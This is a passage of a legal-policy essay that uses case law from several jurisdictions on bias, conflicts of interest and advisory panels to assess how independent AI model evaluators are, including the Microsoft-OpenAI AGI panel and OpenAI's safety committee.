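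The House of Lords also considered independence, using factors from the European Court of Human Rights. These include how members are appointed, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure. Magill did well on the first factor because a public commission had appointed him, not the council whose accounts he was auditing. OpenAI's embedded assessors would do worse on it, because OpenAI chose them.

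Canada's leading case on bias is *Committee for Justice and Liberty v. National Energy Board*, decided in 1976 and reported in 1978. The Supreme Court ruled that Marshall Crowe, who chaired the National Energy Board, could not sit when the board chose between competing applications to build a pipeline in the Mackenzie Valley. He had previously been president of a state-owned corporation involved in studies of the project, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Prior Relationships and the Law of Bias*.

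Canadian courts ask whether there is a "reasonable apprehension of bias". Under the usual wording, given in Open Casebook's *Procedural Fairness*, they consider whether "an informed person, viewing the matter realistically and practically" and thinking it through, would find it "more likely than not" that the decision-maker, consciously or not, would fail to decide fairly. That sounds harder to satisfy than Britain's "real possibility". However, the wording comes from a dissent by Justice de Grandpré, who would have let Crowe stay. The majority disqualified Crowe because he had helped to prepare a project that he would then have to judge. The exact words of the test may therefore matter less than how seriously judges take a particular kind of tie.

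### Connecting the interest to the decision

*Ebner v Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000), decided by the High Court of Australia, concerned two judges with interests in shares of the same large bank. One benefited from a trust that held shares, and the bank had money at stake in his case but was not a party. The other owned shares himself, and the bank was a party to his case.

Under the Australian test, a judge may not sit if "a fair-minded lay observer might reasonably apprehend" that she "might not bring an impartial mind" to the question. The two uses of "might" set a low bar, though the possibility has to be "real and not remote". A complainant must identify what might lead the judge to decide the case on something other than its merits and explain the logical connection between that thing and the feared departure from the merits, so it isn't enough to say only that the judge has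 an "interest".

The High Court of Australia let both judgments stand. Australian law does not automatically disqualify a judge who owns shares in a party, because a case may be far too small to affect a large bank's share price. English law is stricter about financial interests and has a separate rule that automatically disqualifies a judge with a personal interest in the outcome, although judges usually withdraw before anyone needs to apply it.

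The demand for a logical connection is probably the most useful idea here for arguments about AI evaluators, because critics often name a tie without explaining how it could bias an evaluation. Accenture's ties easily pass this test, because Accenture could lose business over a damning safety report on Anthropic. A critic who complains that METR has ties to Anthropic's investors would have to explain more, including which investor could do what to METR and why a staff member writing a report would care.

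The same reasoning applies to opinions. Maitland Chambers' *Locabail (UK) Ltd v (1) Bayfield Properties Ltd* (1999) describes a part-time English judge who had written a lot about personal injury claims, including articles that seemed hostile to insurers. The Court of Appeal thought a judge could publish such work, but it ordered a new trial because he had expressed himself so strongly. By that standard, David Krueger could criticise AI companies in public and still grade them for the AI Safety Index, though his criticism would look worse if he had aimed it at one company just before judging its model.

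A decision-maker's earlier findings are usually less of a problem. LSJ's *High Court May 2026* (2026) reported that the High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed an appeal by the lender SunshineLoans in March 2026. According to the law firm Ashurst, the ruling lets the same judge decide whether a company broke the law and later set the penalty, even though she may already have formed a view of its witnesses. A panel member who found a developer's last model dangerous could therefore probably judge its next one.

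### When a litigant helps to choose the judge

The US case most closely matches the worry that developers pick their own evaluators. A West Virginia jury ordered the coal company Massey to pay $50 million for fraud and other wrongs. Before Massey appealed, its chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer named Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won with 53.3% of the vote, refused three times to withdraw from Massey's case, and voted with the 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict.

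The US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Constitution required Benjamin to withdraw. It found a serious risk of actual bias, without finding that he was biased or had made a deal with Blankenship. Such a risk arises when someone with a personal stake has "significant and disproportionate influence in placing the judge on the case" while the case is pending or imminent. The court considered the size of Blankenship's spending relative to everyone else's, its apparent effect on the election, and the timing. It did not require proof that Benjamin would have lost without the money. The majority compared Blankenship's role to that of a man choosing the judge in his own case without the other side's consent.

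A developer that appoints its own evaluator has more control over who gets the job than Blankenship did, because he still had to persuade voters. But an unpaid researcher whom a developer invites in for six weeks probably feels less grateful than a judge who received $3 million of help. The majority called the facts "extreme by any measure", and Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that the new standard was vague and that it was unclear whether it applied outside judicial elections. The case therefore illustrates the problem with one-sided selection well, but it is a weak basis for predicting that a court would remove a particular evaluator.

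American case law is more settled on financial interests. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor who also acted as a judge received about $12 in costs when he convicted someone, but nothing when he acquitted. The Supreme Court held that this violated the defendant's rights. It has also dismissed some financial interests as "too remote and insubstantial". A small reward that depends on the result can therefore be worse than a larger interest that the result hardly affects.

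### Arbitrators whom one side appoints

Party-appointed arbitrators are the closest legal model for developer-nominated panel members. Arbitration openly lets a party choose someone who will judge its case, which the US Supreme Court objected to in West Virginia. Each party appoints one arbitrator, and these two commonly choose a third. Party-appointed arbitrators must still be impartial towards both parties. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 that this duty applies equally to them and to independently appointed arbitrators, according to *Arbitrators, independence and impartiality* by the dispute resolution service NZDRC.

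The law tolerates these appointments largely because both sides agreed to them and both can make them. If each arbitrator leans slightly towards the party that appointed her, as Puig and Strezhnev's experiment suggests, the two biases may roughly cancel out, and the third arbitrator can decide between them. The parties also get arbitrators who understand their business. Justice Byron White argued in the US Supreme Court's *Commonwealth Coatings Corp. v. Continental Casualty Co.* (1968) that arbitrators are often effective because they are "not apart from but of the marketplace". He saw no reason to automatically disqualify the best-informed candidates.

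That argument about expertise works well for AI panels, but the argument about consent doesn't. When OpenAI picks Apollo Research, nobody picks a second evaluator for the people the model could harm, and nobody asks them whether they accept Apollo. People outside the company have something at stake if a panel's finding can delay a release or reassure the public, even if a developer argues that an assessment isn't a lawsuit and has no opposing party.

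Parties to an arbitration can choose the arbitrators, but in return the arbitrators have to disclose their ties to the parties. Commonwealth Coatings, a painting subcontractor, had gone to arbitration over money it said it was owed. The parties' two arbitrators chose an engineering consultant as the third, supposedly neutral member. He had earned about $12,000 from the main contractor over four or five years, partly for work on the projects in dispute, and hadn't told the subcontractor. His last dealings with the contractor had been about a year earlier. The arbitrators ruled unanimously against the subcontractor. The US Supreme Court set the award aside, even though the subcontractor didn't claim that the engineer had actually been biased. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that courts should be even stricter with arbitrators than with judges, because nobody can appeal an arbitrator's decision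 on the facts or the law.

The three dissenters thought this was unfair to the engineer. He had worked for "most of the contractors in Puerto Rico", and the subcontractor's own lawyer, a friend of the engineer, admitted that he probably wouldn't have objected if he had known. Most US courts have since read the case narrowly. Davidson (2012), an arbitrator himself, wrote that a party must show more than an appearance of bias to overturn an award, except in the federal appeals circuit that covers the western states. White's advice on disclosure is still sensible for evaluators. He wanted arbitrators to reveal financial dealings they were still negotiating, as well as past ones. This would presumably cover discussions about jobs like the ones METR disclosed.

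Britain's leading case, the UK Supreme Court's *Halliburton Co v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd* (2020), is about an arbitrator who took other work from one side. The oil services company Halliburton was in a dispute with its insurer, Chubb, after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. A court appointed one of the arbitrators, who then accepted an appointment from Chubb in a related case without telling Halliburton. He also accepted a nomination from another insurer in a claim over the same disaster. Halliburton asked the courts to remove him.

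The law firm Slaughter and May's *Halliburton v Chubb* explains that the judges decided arbitrators in England have a legal duty to disclose matters that could raise doubts about their impartiality, but still rejected the challenge. One reason was that the law on disclosure had been unclear when the arbitrator took the later appointments. A failure to disclose therefore counts against an arbitrator under English law, but the observer still has to consider everything else. An AI evaluator would be in a similar position if it agreed to a second assignment for a developer while still writing its report on the first.

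An English judge also rejected Manchester City football club's complaint about how arbitrators joined the Premier League's standing panel and the money they received for serving on it. The judge applied the UK Supreme Court's reasoning from Halliburton and saw no real possibility of bias. A developer that paid a fixed group of evaluators could cite this case, although the public never agreed to the developer's list in the way that clubs agree to the Premier League's rules when they join.

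### A seven-member panel

Suppose a panel of seven must decide whether a new model has crossed a danger threshold, and a yes would delay the model's release. The developer nominated one member, who has no other tie to it. A second member owns shares in the developer, a third left its staff ten months ago, and a fourth works for a rival. The other three have no relevant ties. No court has ruled on a panel like this, so the table is a prediction, based on the assumption that the tests apply to the panel at all.

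| Member | UK | Canada | Australia | US Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's nominee | Probably stays | Probably stays | Probably stays | Probably stays, unless the developer picked her for this model |
| Shareholder | Withdraws | Probably withdraws | Withdraws if the finding could noticeably affect her shares | Withdraws unless her stake is remote or trivial |
| Former employee | Depends on her old job | Withdraws if she worked on the model or its tests | Depends on her old job | Probably stays, unless she would be judging her own work |
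| Rival's employee | Probably withdraws | Probably withdraws | Probably withdraws | Probably withdraws |

The developer's nominee is the hardest to remove. An informed observer would know that parties in arbitration often nominate arbitrators, and would need more than the nomination itself to suspect bias. It would count against her if the developer could dismiss her, or if she hoped it would nominate her again. In Australia, a complainant would have to identify that hope and explain how it could affect her answer. Under Caperton, timing would matter too. If the developer named her years earlier, under a rule that gave it one seat, it couldn't have known which model she would judge, but if it chose her last month, after seeing worrying test results, the choice would look much more like Blankenship's.

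The amounts matter for the shareholder. If she owns $400,000 of shares and a delay would cut the price by 5%, saying yes would cost her $20,000. Her finding would directly affect her money, so she would probably have to withdraw everywhere. If her pension fund holds $400 of the same shares, she would lose $20, and a court would probably ignore it. The mayor in Tumey had even less at stake in each case, but his payment depended entirely on his verdict, whereas a pension fund's value hardly changes with one panel's finding.

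None of the four tests sets a number of months after which an old job stops mattering. Ten months is slightly less than the gap in Commonwealth Coatings, where the arbitrator still had to disclose his work. What the former employee did at the developer matters more than when she left. If she designed the model's safeguards, she would be judging her own work, much as Crowe would have been, and she should withdraw under all four tests. Even the US test, which is usually the least demanding, would probably exclude her, because the Supreme Court has overturned convictions by a judge who had himself brought the charges. If she sold office software subscriptions for the company, most observers wouldn't care. The case is harder if she trained an earlier model on which the new one builds. A Canadian court might well exclude her, and a British one could decide either way. If she kept her shares, however,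 she would be in the same position as the shareholder.

The rival's employee is paid by a company that could win customers if the developer's model came out late. The US Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument when it stopped a board of optometrists from judging their competitors. A looser link to a rival can be harder to judge. When Britain's Competition Commission investigated the airport owner BAA, one of the Commission's experts had ties to a pension fund that had joined a bid for one of BAA's airports, as Local Government Lawyer reported. A tribunal found apparent bias, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2010.

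The rival's employee could lean either way. Her company might want a competitor delayed, or it might be about to release a similar model and prefer a lenient reading of the threshold. Either interest would give her a reason to depart from the evidence, and an observer wouldn't need to know which was stronger.

The panel could not defend itself by saying that all seven members agreed, because the award set aside in Commonwealth Coatings was also unanimous. Members without conflicts can often outvote a conflicted one, as on the FDA's committees, but courts are right not to rely on this, since a knowledgeable member can persuade the others before the vote.

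If the shareholder, the former employee and the rival's employee all withdrew, four members would remain, including the nominee, and they could split two to two. A panel should therefore decide in advance how many members it needs and what happens in a tie. A panel can also replace a member whom the law would allow to stay. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Hendry v State of Western Australia (No 3)* (2025), a lawyer in the case had once donated to a fundraiser for the judge's relative. The judge refused to disqualify himself, but the court still planned to give the case to another judge.

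### When every expert has a tie

The example was fairly easy because three members had no ties. In a field where many experts have worked for, advised or taken something from a developer, strict rules might leave nobody to serve on a panel. Two legal exceptions, waiver and necessity, could help.

Waiver means that the people entitled to object choose not to. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules at the time of *Commonwealth Coatings*, arbitrators were asked to disclose anything that might suggest bias, and a clerk passed it on to the parties. The arbitrator stayed if both parties agreed in writing, and the association appointed a replacement if either refused. People can also lose the right to object by waiting too long. In the Federal Court of Appeal's *Energy Probe v. Atomic Energy Control Board* (1984), a Canadian campaign group challenged a nuclear licence because a member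 of the regulator ran a company that did business with the applicant. The court found no direct financial bias, and it would not consider a reasonable apprehension of bias because the group had not raised it at trial.

Waiver fits AI panels badly because it is often unclear who could give it. The developer could accept the rival's employee, since the developer is the one she might treat unfairly, but it could not sensibly accept the shareholder on behalf of everyone else. *When not to sit* (Cooper, 2007) tells members of British tribunals to avoid a reasonable apprehension of bias among the parties "or other stakeholders in the outcome". For a frontier model, these stakeholders could include most of the public. A government office could perhaps waive objections for them, but only if it knew about the ties in question, such as a job offer to a panel member.

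The doctrine of necessity applies when disqualifying everyone with a tie would leave nobody to decide. The High Court of Australia quotes an earlier explanation that people cannot use the rules on bias to frustrate a law that gives a task to a particular tribunal. If a statute required this panel, and no other body, to rule on the danger threshold, and every eligible expert had worked for a developer, the panel could go ahead because otherwise nobody would apply the threshold.

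A developer shouldn't be able to use this exception only because experts without ties to it are scarce. If four of the seven members can lawfully decide, the other three aren't necessary. They also aren't necessary if the government could appoint a foreign academic or train someone over the next year. The argument is even weaker for a voluntary assessment, because no statute requires a particular organisation to carry it out. The exception lets a conflicted panel give an answer but doesn't make its members impartial, so readers would still have good reason to discount that answer.

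The exception is often unnecessary if the informed observer is expected to understand the field. If nearly every evaluator uses free computing power from several developers, that tie is a poor reason to exclude one of them, just as it would have been odd to look for an engineer in Puerto Rico who had never worked for a contractor. Shares in a developer or a current salary from one are stronger reasons, because many experts have neither.

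A second decision-maker can also make up for a conflict of interest in the first. Porter complained that Magill had acted as investigator, prosecutor and judge. The House of Lords saw some force in this, but a court had reheard her case in full over 23 days and could replace his decision with its own. A panel with conflicted members could therefore make a first assessment if a body without such conflicts could repeat it in full. That body would need the same access to the model, the internal data and the staff. If it received only a redacted report, it could check the panel's reasoning but not whether the panel had missed or left out something important.

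## Does a panel that only advises owe the same fairness as a body that decides?

The seven-member panel in the last example could delay a release by its own vote. Most panels that evaluate frontier models have no such power, and courts usually expect less fairness from a body that only advises. Courts expect more when the body's report directly harms someone or when the decision-maker relies heavily on its advice. A panel that exists only by contract may owe little more than the contract requires.

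### Why fairness usually follows legal effect

In administrative law, fairness requires a public body to give the people it affects a chance to answer the case against them, and to be free from actual and apparent bias. *Report files for Ainsworth v. Criminal Justice Commission (1992) 175 CLR 564* quotes the usual Australian formula, which applies this duty to administrative decisions that affect "rights, interests and legitimate expectations".

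A regulator that withdraws a company's licence takes something from the company, so it should let the company reply and consider the case with an open mind. An adviser who writes a memo about the licence takes nothing away, because the regulator can ignore the memo. Holding advisers to the same standard would also be impractical, because officials get much of their information from applicants, rivals and campaigners who want a particular result. If all these sources had to be impartial, very few decisions would be lawful.

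This reasoning holds only if the report does no harm by itself and the decision-maker is really free to ignore it.

### A report that damages a reputation

Queensland's Criminal Justice Commission, a statutory body, examined what might go wrong if the state allowed poker machines. The contents list of its *Gaming machine concerns and regulations* (1991) puts Ainsworth Consolidated Industries first among the manufacturers that prompted "criminal intelligence concerns". Survive Law's *Ainsworth v Criminal Justice Commission (1992) 175 CLR 564* explains that the Commission had to present its report to the speaker of the state parliament and a minister. The Commission recommended keeping the Ainsworth group out of the industry without first giving it a hearing.

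The report changed nobody's legal rights, since the government still had to decide who could supply the machines. Even so, the High Court of Australia held in 1992 that the Commission should have heard the companies, because the report damaged their business reputation. The court couldn't quash a report that had no legal effect, so it formally declared that the Commission had acted unfairly. The companies could show the declaration to customers and regulators, but the report still existed.

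An Australian government institute that published a damning report on a developer's model would be in much the same position. Customers might leave the developer even if no official acted on the report, so the institute would probably have to show the developer its main criticisms and consider the reply before publishing.

Fairness law protects developers from hostile panels much better than it protects the public from friendly ones, because Ainsworth is much less useful for challenging a report that is too favourable. If a panel with ties to a developer wrongly cleared a model, the developer would have no reason to challenge the report. The people whom the model endangered would, but a court might decide that the report affected them no more than anyone else. A rival would have a better case if the government then gave the developer a contract that the rival had also bid for.

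### An adviser who hardly mattered

The dispute in *Hot Holdings Pty Ltd v Creasy* (High Court of Australia, 2002) began when Western Australia opened land for exploration and several companies applied for much the same area within a minute of each other. Hot Holdings won a ballot for priority, but the Minister for Mines still had to decide who got the licence. His department sent him a memo recommending Hot Holdings, and he followed it.

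Victor Miasi, a manager in the department, owned 40,000 shares in a company that had an option to buy 80% of the licence if Hot Holdings got it. He had not disclosed this to his colleagues or the minister. Miasi was in the room when two other officials agreed on the recommendation, and he arranged the first draft of the memo, which others then rewrote substantially. The minister, who did not know about the shares, considered the memo for six weeks and met a government lawyer and another official.

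A lower court quashed the licence because the minister had unknowingly acted on tainted advice. The High Court restored it by six votes to one. Chief Justice Murray Gleeson pointed out that the conflicted person might have been the typist or the head of the department, and that no sensible observer would treat the two alike. Justice Michael McHugh thought a court should consider the adviser's interest, their part in the process, and how independently the decision-maker had thought about the matter. Miasi's part was too small to undo the decision, and nobody had shown what his shares were worth or how much the licence would have affected their value.

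Another official, William Phillips, had more influence over the memo, and his adult son owned shares in the same company. The majority disregarded the son's shares because they would not have disqualified Phillips even if he had made the decision himself.

Gleeson contrasted Miasi with a junior immigration officer in *Baker v. Canada* (1999). The officer's notes gave an impression of racial and other bias, and a superior used them to refuse a woman's application. The Supreme Court of Canada set the refusal aside, partly because the junior officer's role was so central that his notes served as the reasons for the decision.

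Justice Michael Kirby dissented in Hot Holdings, arguing that the validity of a decision shouldn't depend on whether a conflicted official used his influence, which outsiders can rarely discover. He also thought early disclosure would avoid years of expensive litigation. He was probably right about disclosure, but his approach would punish Hot Holdings, which had done nothing wrong, for a conflict that an official had kept secret.

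### A prosecutor who joined the deliberations

Three of the judges in *Hot Holdings* left open what would happen if a conflicted adviser had played a bigger part. The High Court of Australia answered much of that question in *Isbester v Knox City Council* (2015). Tania Isbester had pleaded guilty to an offence after her dog injured a person in an attack, and the council then had to decide whether to destroy the dog.

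Kirsten Hughes, a council officer, had brought the charges. She also arranged a three-person panel to consider Izzy's fate, gave it evidence and sat on it. Only one member, Angelo Kourambas, was designated to decide, and he ordered the dog destroyed after a detailed discussion with the other two. Hughes drafted a statement of his reasons for him to sign.

All five judges agreed to quash the order. Hughes had no money at stake, but someone who prosecutes a case may want her view of it vindicated. The council argued that Kourambas had made the decision, and the court replied that Hughes's interest might have affected his thinking as well as her own. The court stressed that it was not commenting on how Hughes had actually behaved.

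Justice Stephen Gageler adapted the test from Ebner to decisions that several people shape. A complainant has to explain how the interest might have affected the conflicted person's judgment and how that person might have affected the final decision. Hughes might have formed a fixed view as prosecutor, expressed it to the panel and so influenced both the panel's recommendation and Kourambas's acceptance of it. A reasonable observer could take these possibilities seriously, and the court did not need proof that any of them had happened.

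An AI evaluator who had designed the safeguard under review would have the same kind of interest, even if her panel only advised a regulator.

### How much did the conflicted person shape the outcome?

Together, these cases suggest a working question for advisory panels: how much might the conflicted person's part have shaped the outcome?

| Case | Conflicted person | Part in the decision | Result |
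|---|---|---|---|
| Stollery (Australia, 1972) | A manager who said a greyhound owner had tried to bribe him | Sat on the board and stayed silently in the room | Quashed |
| Baker (Canada, 1999) | A junior officer whose notes suggested prejudice | Wrote the recommendation and, in effect, the reasons | Set aside |
| Hot Holdings (Australia, 2002) | An official with shares | Arranged a first draft that others rewrote | Stood |
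| Isbester (Australia, 2015) | The officer who had prosecuted | Joined the deliberations and drafted the reasons | Quashed |

Miasi and the manager in Stollery both sat quietly while others talked, yet only the manager's presence undid a decision. One difference is that the manager's colleagues knew he was the accuser and might have felt unable to speak freely in front of him, while Miasi's colleagues didn't know about his shares. But relying on that difference would perversely reward people for hiding their interests, which is a good argument for Kirby's emphasis on disclosure. The manager also stayed for the board's deliberations, whereas Miasi attended an early meeting about a memo.

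Suppose a minister can suspend an AI model after taking advice from a panel of five, and one member is negotiating for a job at the developer. If she only checked references in a chapter others wrote, a court would probably let the minister's decision stand. If she wrote the chapter on hacking and the minister copied it into his reasons, a court might well quash the decision, even if the other four members had no ties to the developer.

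The minister's other sources of information would matter too. In Hot Holdings, the minister could read submissions from every applicant and consult his own lawyer. A minister who relied on the only evaluators with access to a developer's unreleased models would have hardly any way to check their advice, so he would have little basis for rejecting it even though he was legally free to do so. A conflict of interest on such a panel could therefore matter almost as much as a conflict of his own.

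How neutral someone must be also depends on their job. Elected councillors can express strong views about a building project before they vote on it, and a minister who decides on grounds of national interest can openly follow government policy. An expert who answers a technical question has less excuse for a fixed opinion. So an observer might expect more neutrality from a scientific panel than from the politician it advises, even though only the politician can decide.

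### Conflicted experts in EU medicines cases

EU courts are stricter about advisers. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles people to have its institutions handle their affairs impartially. The courts read this as requiring institutions to organise their procedures to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias. A reasonable doubt about an expert's impartiality is enough if the institution can't dispel it, so a company doesn't have to prove that the expert was biased.

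The best examples come from medicines. The European Commission makes the final decision on many drugs, but it relies on an opinion from a scientific committee at the European Medicines Agency. That committee reviewed a hormone cream made by the German company August Wolff, which was in litigation with Germany's medicines regulator over the product. The committee chose an employee of the same regulator as its main rapporteur, the person who leads the scientific assessment. In 2019 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, annulled the restrictions the Commission had imposed on the cream, without requiring August Wolff to show that the rapporteur had slanted the assessment.

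In 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence from the French company D & A Pharma. An expert with ties to a rival product had taken part in a group that advised the committee, which in turn advised the Commission. Miasi was also some distance from the minister, but the Australian judges asked what he had contributed, whereas the Court of Justice seems to have been more concerned that someone with a conflict had been in a position to contribute at all.

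Courts still have to decide what counts as a tie to industry. In 2020 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise a cancer drug from the Spanish company Pharma Mar because of experts' links to possible competitors. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2023 and sent the case back, holding that the lower court had wrongly treated a university hospital as a pharmaceutical company. The same question would arise in AI if an expert worked at a university that sold models through a spin-off or depended on a developer's grants.

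A developer under investigation after an alert from the EU's scientific panel on AI would probably cite these judgments. The Commission could answer that the alert only prompted it to investigate, and that it then gathered its own evidence. That answer would be much weaker if the Commission had simply adopted the panel's analysis.

Under the EU approach, a company can object without reconstructing what happened in a private meeting. But the approach can also undo a sound decision because of one expert who did not influence it, and the delay may harm patients or the public.

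### American rules on federal advisory panels

The United States regulates the membership of many advisory panels. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers most groups of outsiders that a federal agency sets up or uses for advice. A panel's membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the tasks to be performed. The agency must also take steps to ensure that neither it nor any special interest inappropriately influences the advice. Meetings are usually open to the public.

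This law protects the quality of public advice, even when a report affects nobody's legal rights. So in principle it covers overly friendly panels, which fall outside the Ainsworth ruling.

Courts disagree about whether they can enforce the balance rule, partly because the rule is vague. No statute specifies, for example, how many independent toxicologists a panel needs to balance one chemical company employee. In 2008 the federal appeals court for the western states refused to decide whether some trade committees needed a public health representative, because it found no usable standard to apply.

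More recent rulings have gone the other way. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who received its grants from its advisory committees, supposedly to make the committees more independent. Critics argued that this removed academics but kept scientists with industry ties. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Boston held that judges could review whether the policy breached the Act's rules on balance and inappropriate influence. A few weeks later, the appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled that the agency had not properly justified the policy. A strict conflict rule can make a panel less balanced if the rule counts only some kinds of ties. An AI panel would have this problem if it excluded everyone with a grant from an AI safety foundation but admitted consultants to developers.

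Even a successful lawsuit may come too late to stop a panel's report. In 2025 two environmental groups sued the Energy Department over five researchers it had privately recruited to write a report on climate change. The department dissolved the panel within weeks, but it had already published the report.

The Act would probably apply to a panel that a US agency created to advise it on frontier models, but not normally to evaluators whom Anthropic or OpenAI invited in. The Supreme Court has also interpreted "uses" narrowly. In 1989 it held that the Act did not cover an American Bar Association committee, although the Justice Department regularly asked for the committee's views on possible judges. An agency could perhaps ask METR for advice in the same way without making METR subject to the Act.

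### The Microsoft-OpenAI AGI panel

Lawmakers and courts did not design these rules for panels that two companies create by contract, such as the "independent expert panel" that was to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI's board had been responsible for deciding when the company had reached AGI before Microsoft (2025) announced the panel in October 2025, even though OpenAI stood to gain from deciding that it had.

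A declaration of AGI would affect Microsoft's exclusive rights, while the panel's confirmation would end the revenue sharing between Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the terms that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Glenn Lockwood, who summarised the deal, notes that this category did not include model weights or architectures. Microsoft would keep its rights to those, though he found the terms unclear on how the two kinds of rights differed. Microsoft's licence to models and products would last until 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier.

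OpenAI therefore had reasons to want a yes and Microsoft had reasons to want a no, but their interests were not completely opposed, because Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI. Edwards (2025), in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, put the value of that stake at about $135 billion. On a crude calculation, if a yes saved OpenAI $1 billion in payments to Microsoft, Microsoft would lose $1 billion as a partner and gain $270 million as a shareholder.

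The announcement did not name the panel's members or explain who would choose them, how many there would be or whether they could own shares in either company. It also gave no criteria for AGI. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed, but they did not disclose the definition. The Information had reported in 2024 that an earlier agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. If the contract still contained a similar test, the panel would have needed expertise in accounting at least as much as in computer science.

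The panel lasted only six months, at least on paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that on 27 April 2026 the companies announced new terms that removed the AGI clause. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that, as a result, there was no longer a panel to verify AGI and OpenAI had no formal obligation to announce reaching it.

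| Subject | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying AGI | Independent expert panel | No panel |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Until 2032 and not exclusive, however far AI advances |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap, whether or not AGI arrives |
| Selling through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |

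In *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, Malik (2026) reported in July that Microsoft and OpenAI had revised their partnership again, ending Microsoft's exclusive access to OpenAI's models. Without exclusive rights that end at AGI, the companies have much less need for anyone to verify that AGI has been reached. The clause therefore doesn't seem to be in force in December 2026, and neither company appears to have publicly named any member of the panel.

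The companies understandably dropped the panel, since fixed dates are easier to plan around than an argument about what AGI means. But the public lost the prospect of an outside check on a claim that could affect regulation and investment. A panel that two companies create by contract lasts only as long as both want it, whereas a developer can't abolish a panel that Parliament or Congress has set up.

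### What English law would expect of such a panel

In expert determination under English law, the parties to a contract agree that a specialist will settle a particular question, such as the value of some shares or the rent for a building. The specialist's answer usually binds them. Unlike an arbitrator, the expert can normally rely on her own knowledge without holding a hearing. The parties can also sue her for negligence, which they generally can't do to an arbitrator.

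The leading case on bias is *Macro v Thompson*, reported in 1997, which involved an auditor who valued shares in family companies. The English High Court held that the test for an expert is actual partiality, not the appearance of it. This makes sense for auditors, because a company pays its auditor and everyone who agrees to let him value its shares knows that. If apparent bias were enough to disqualify him, the agreement would often fail at once.

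Suppose the AGI panel had operated under English law and confirmed AGI, and one of its members owned $400,000 of OpenAI shares. A judge with that interest would almost certainly have to withdraw. But to overturn the panel's answer for bias, Microsoft would need proof that the member had actually favoured OpenAI, and it would be unlikely to find any.

Microsoft might have had a better argument based on the contract. The companies had announced an "independent" panel, and if the contract used that word too, Microsoft could have claimed that a group including an OpenAI shareholder was not the panel it had agreed to. A court would have had to decide what the companies meant by independence. The companies could have avoided the problem by explicitly barring shareholders or by letting each side object to proposed members.

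English courts also check whether the expert answered the question in the contract. If the contract defined AGI by profits and the panel judged reasoning ability instead, its answer would not bind the companies. If the panel applied the right definition but judged poorly, the companies would probably still be bound, unless the contract allowed a challenge for obvious mistakes. Members of the public could hardly use either argument, because they weren't parties to the contract and couldn't read the definition.

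This is only an analogy, since both companies are American and probably did not choose English law. Courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, also distinguish expert determination from arbitration, but they would apply their own rules and the contract's exact words.

### What a private evaluator owes

A private evaluator that publishes a nonbinding report usually owes no general legal duty of fairness to the developer or the public. Courts developed the rules in Ainsworth and Isbester for bodies that exercise public power, which METR does not have.

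Public-law duties of fairness might be more likely to apply to an evaluator if a government relied on it. In 1987 the English Court of Appeal agreed to review the decisions of the Panel on Takeovers and Mergers, a private body with no statutory powers, because it regulated company takeovers in practice and the government's system depended on it. A few years later the same court refused to review a decision of the Jockey Club, whose authority over a racehorse owner came from a contract. An evaluator might resemble the takeover panel if developers needed its approval to sell to the government. An evaluator that a developer invites in for six weeks is much more like the Jockey Club, but has even less power.

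Under ordinary private law, the evaluator must still keep its promises to the developer, including any about confidential material or advance notice of findings. The developer can also sue over false statements that damage it, though in England a company must show serious financial loss to win a defamation case. As with Ainsworth, these rules mostly protect the developer from reports that are too harsh.

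People who rely on a report that is too favourable have a much weaker legal position. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors did not owe a duty of care to investors who used the audited accounts when deciding whether to buy shares. A hospital that bought an AI system because of an overly favourable evaluation would probably also struggle to show that the evaluator owed it a duty of care, unless the evaluator had written the report for the hospital or knew that the hospital would rely on it for that purchase.

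A private evaluator arguably has a moral duty that goes further than this. If it publicly claims to be independent, it is asking people to trust conclusions they can't check, so it should disclose any ties that could reasonably make them doubt those conclusions. It should also let the developer correct factual mistakes, as a public body in Australia might have to, but the developer should not decide how serious the findings are.

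The evaluator doesn't have to be as detached as a judge. A campaign group that is honest about its views can publish a hostile assessment of a model, just as the developer can publish a flattering one, and readers can then allow for the bias in both.

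## Which bodies can stop or bind a developer, and how independent are they?

METR and Apollo can embarrass a developer, but they can't stop it from releasing a model. A few other bodies can give a developer orders, and some of them are much less independent of the developer than METR is. But a public regulator can have both power and independence, because it can give orders to a developer without depending on it for funding or appointments.

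### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee started in May 2024. Silicon Republic reported that Sam Altman ran it with the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Its other members included OpenAI's heads of security, preparedness and safety systems. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and send recommendations to the board. Altman and his staff were therefore reviewing their own work, and the board could ignore their recommendations.

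Altman left the Committee later that year. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. By November 2025 he led a panel of four that could halt a release, according to *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025).

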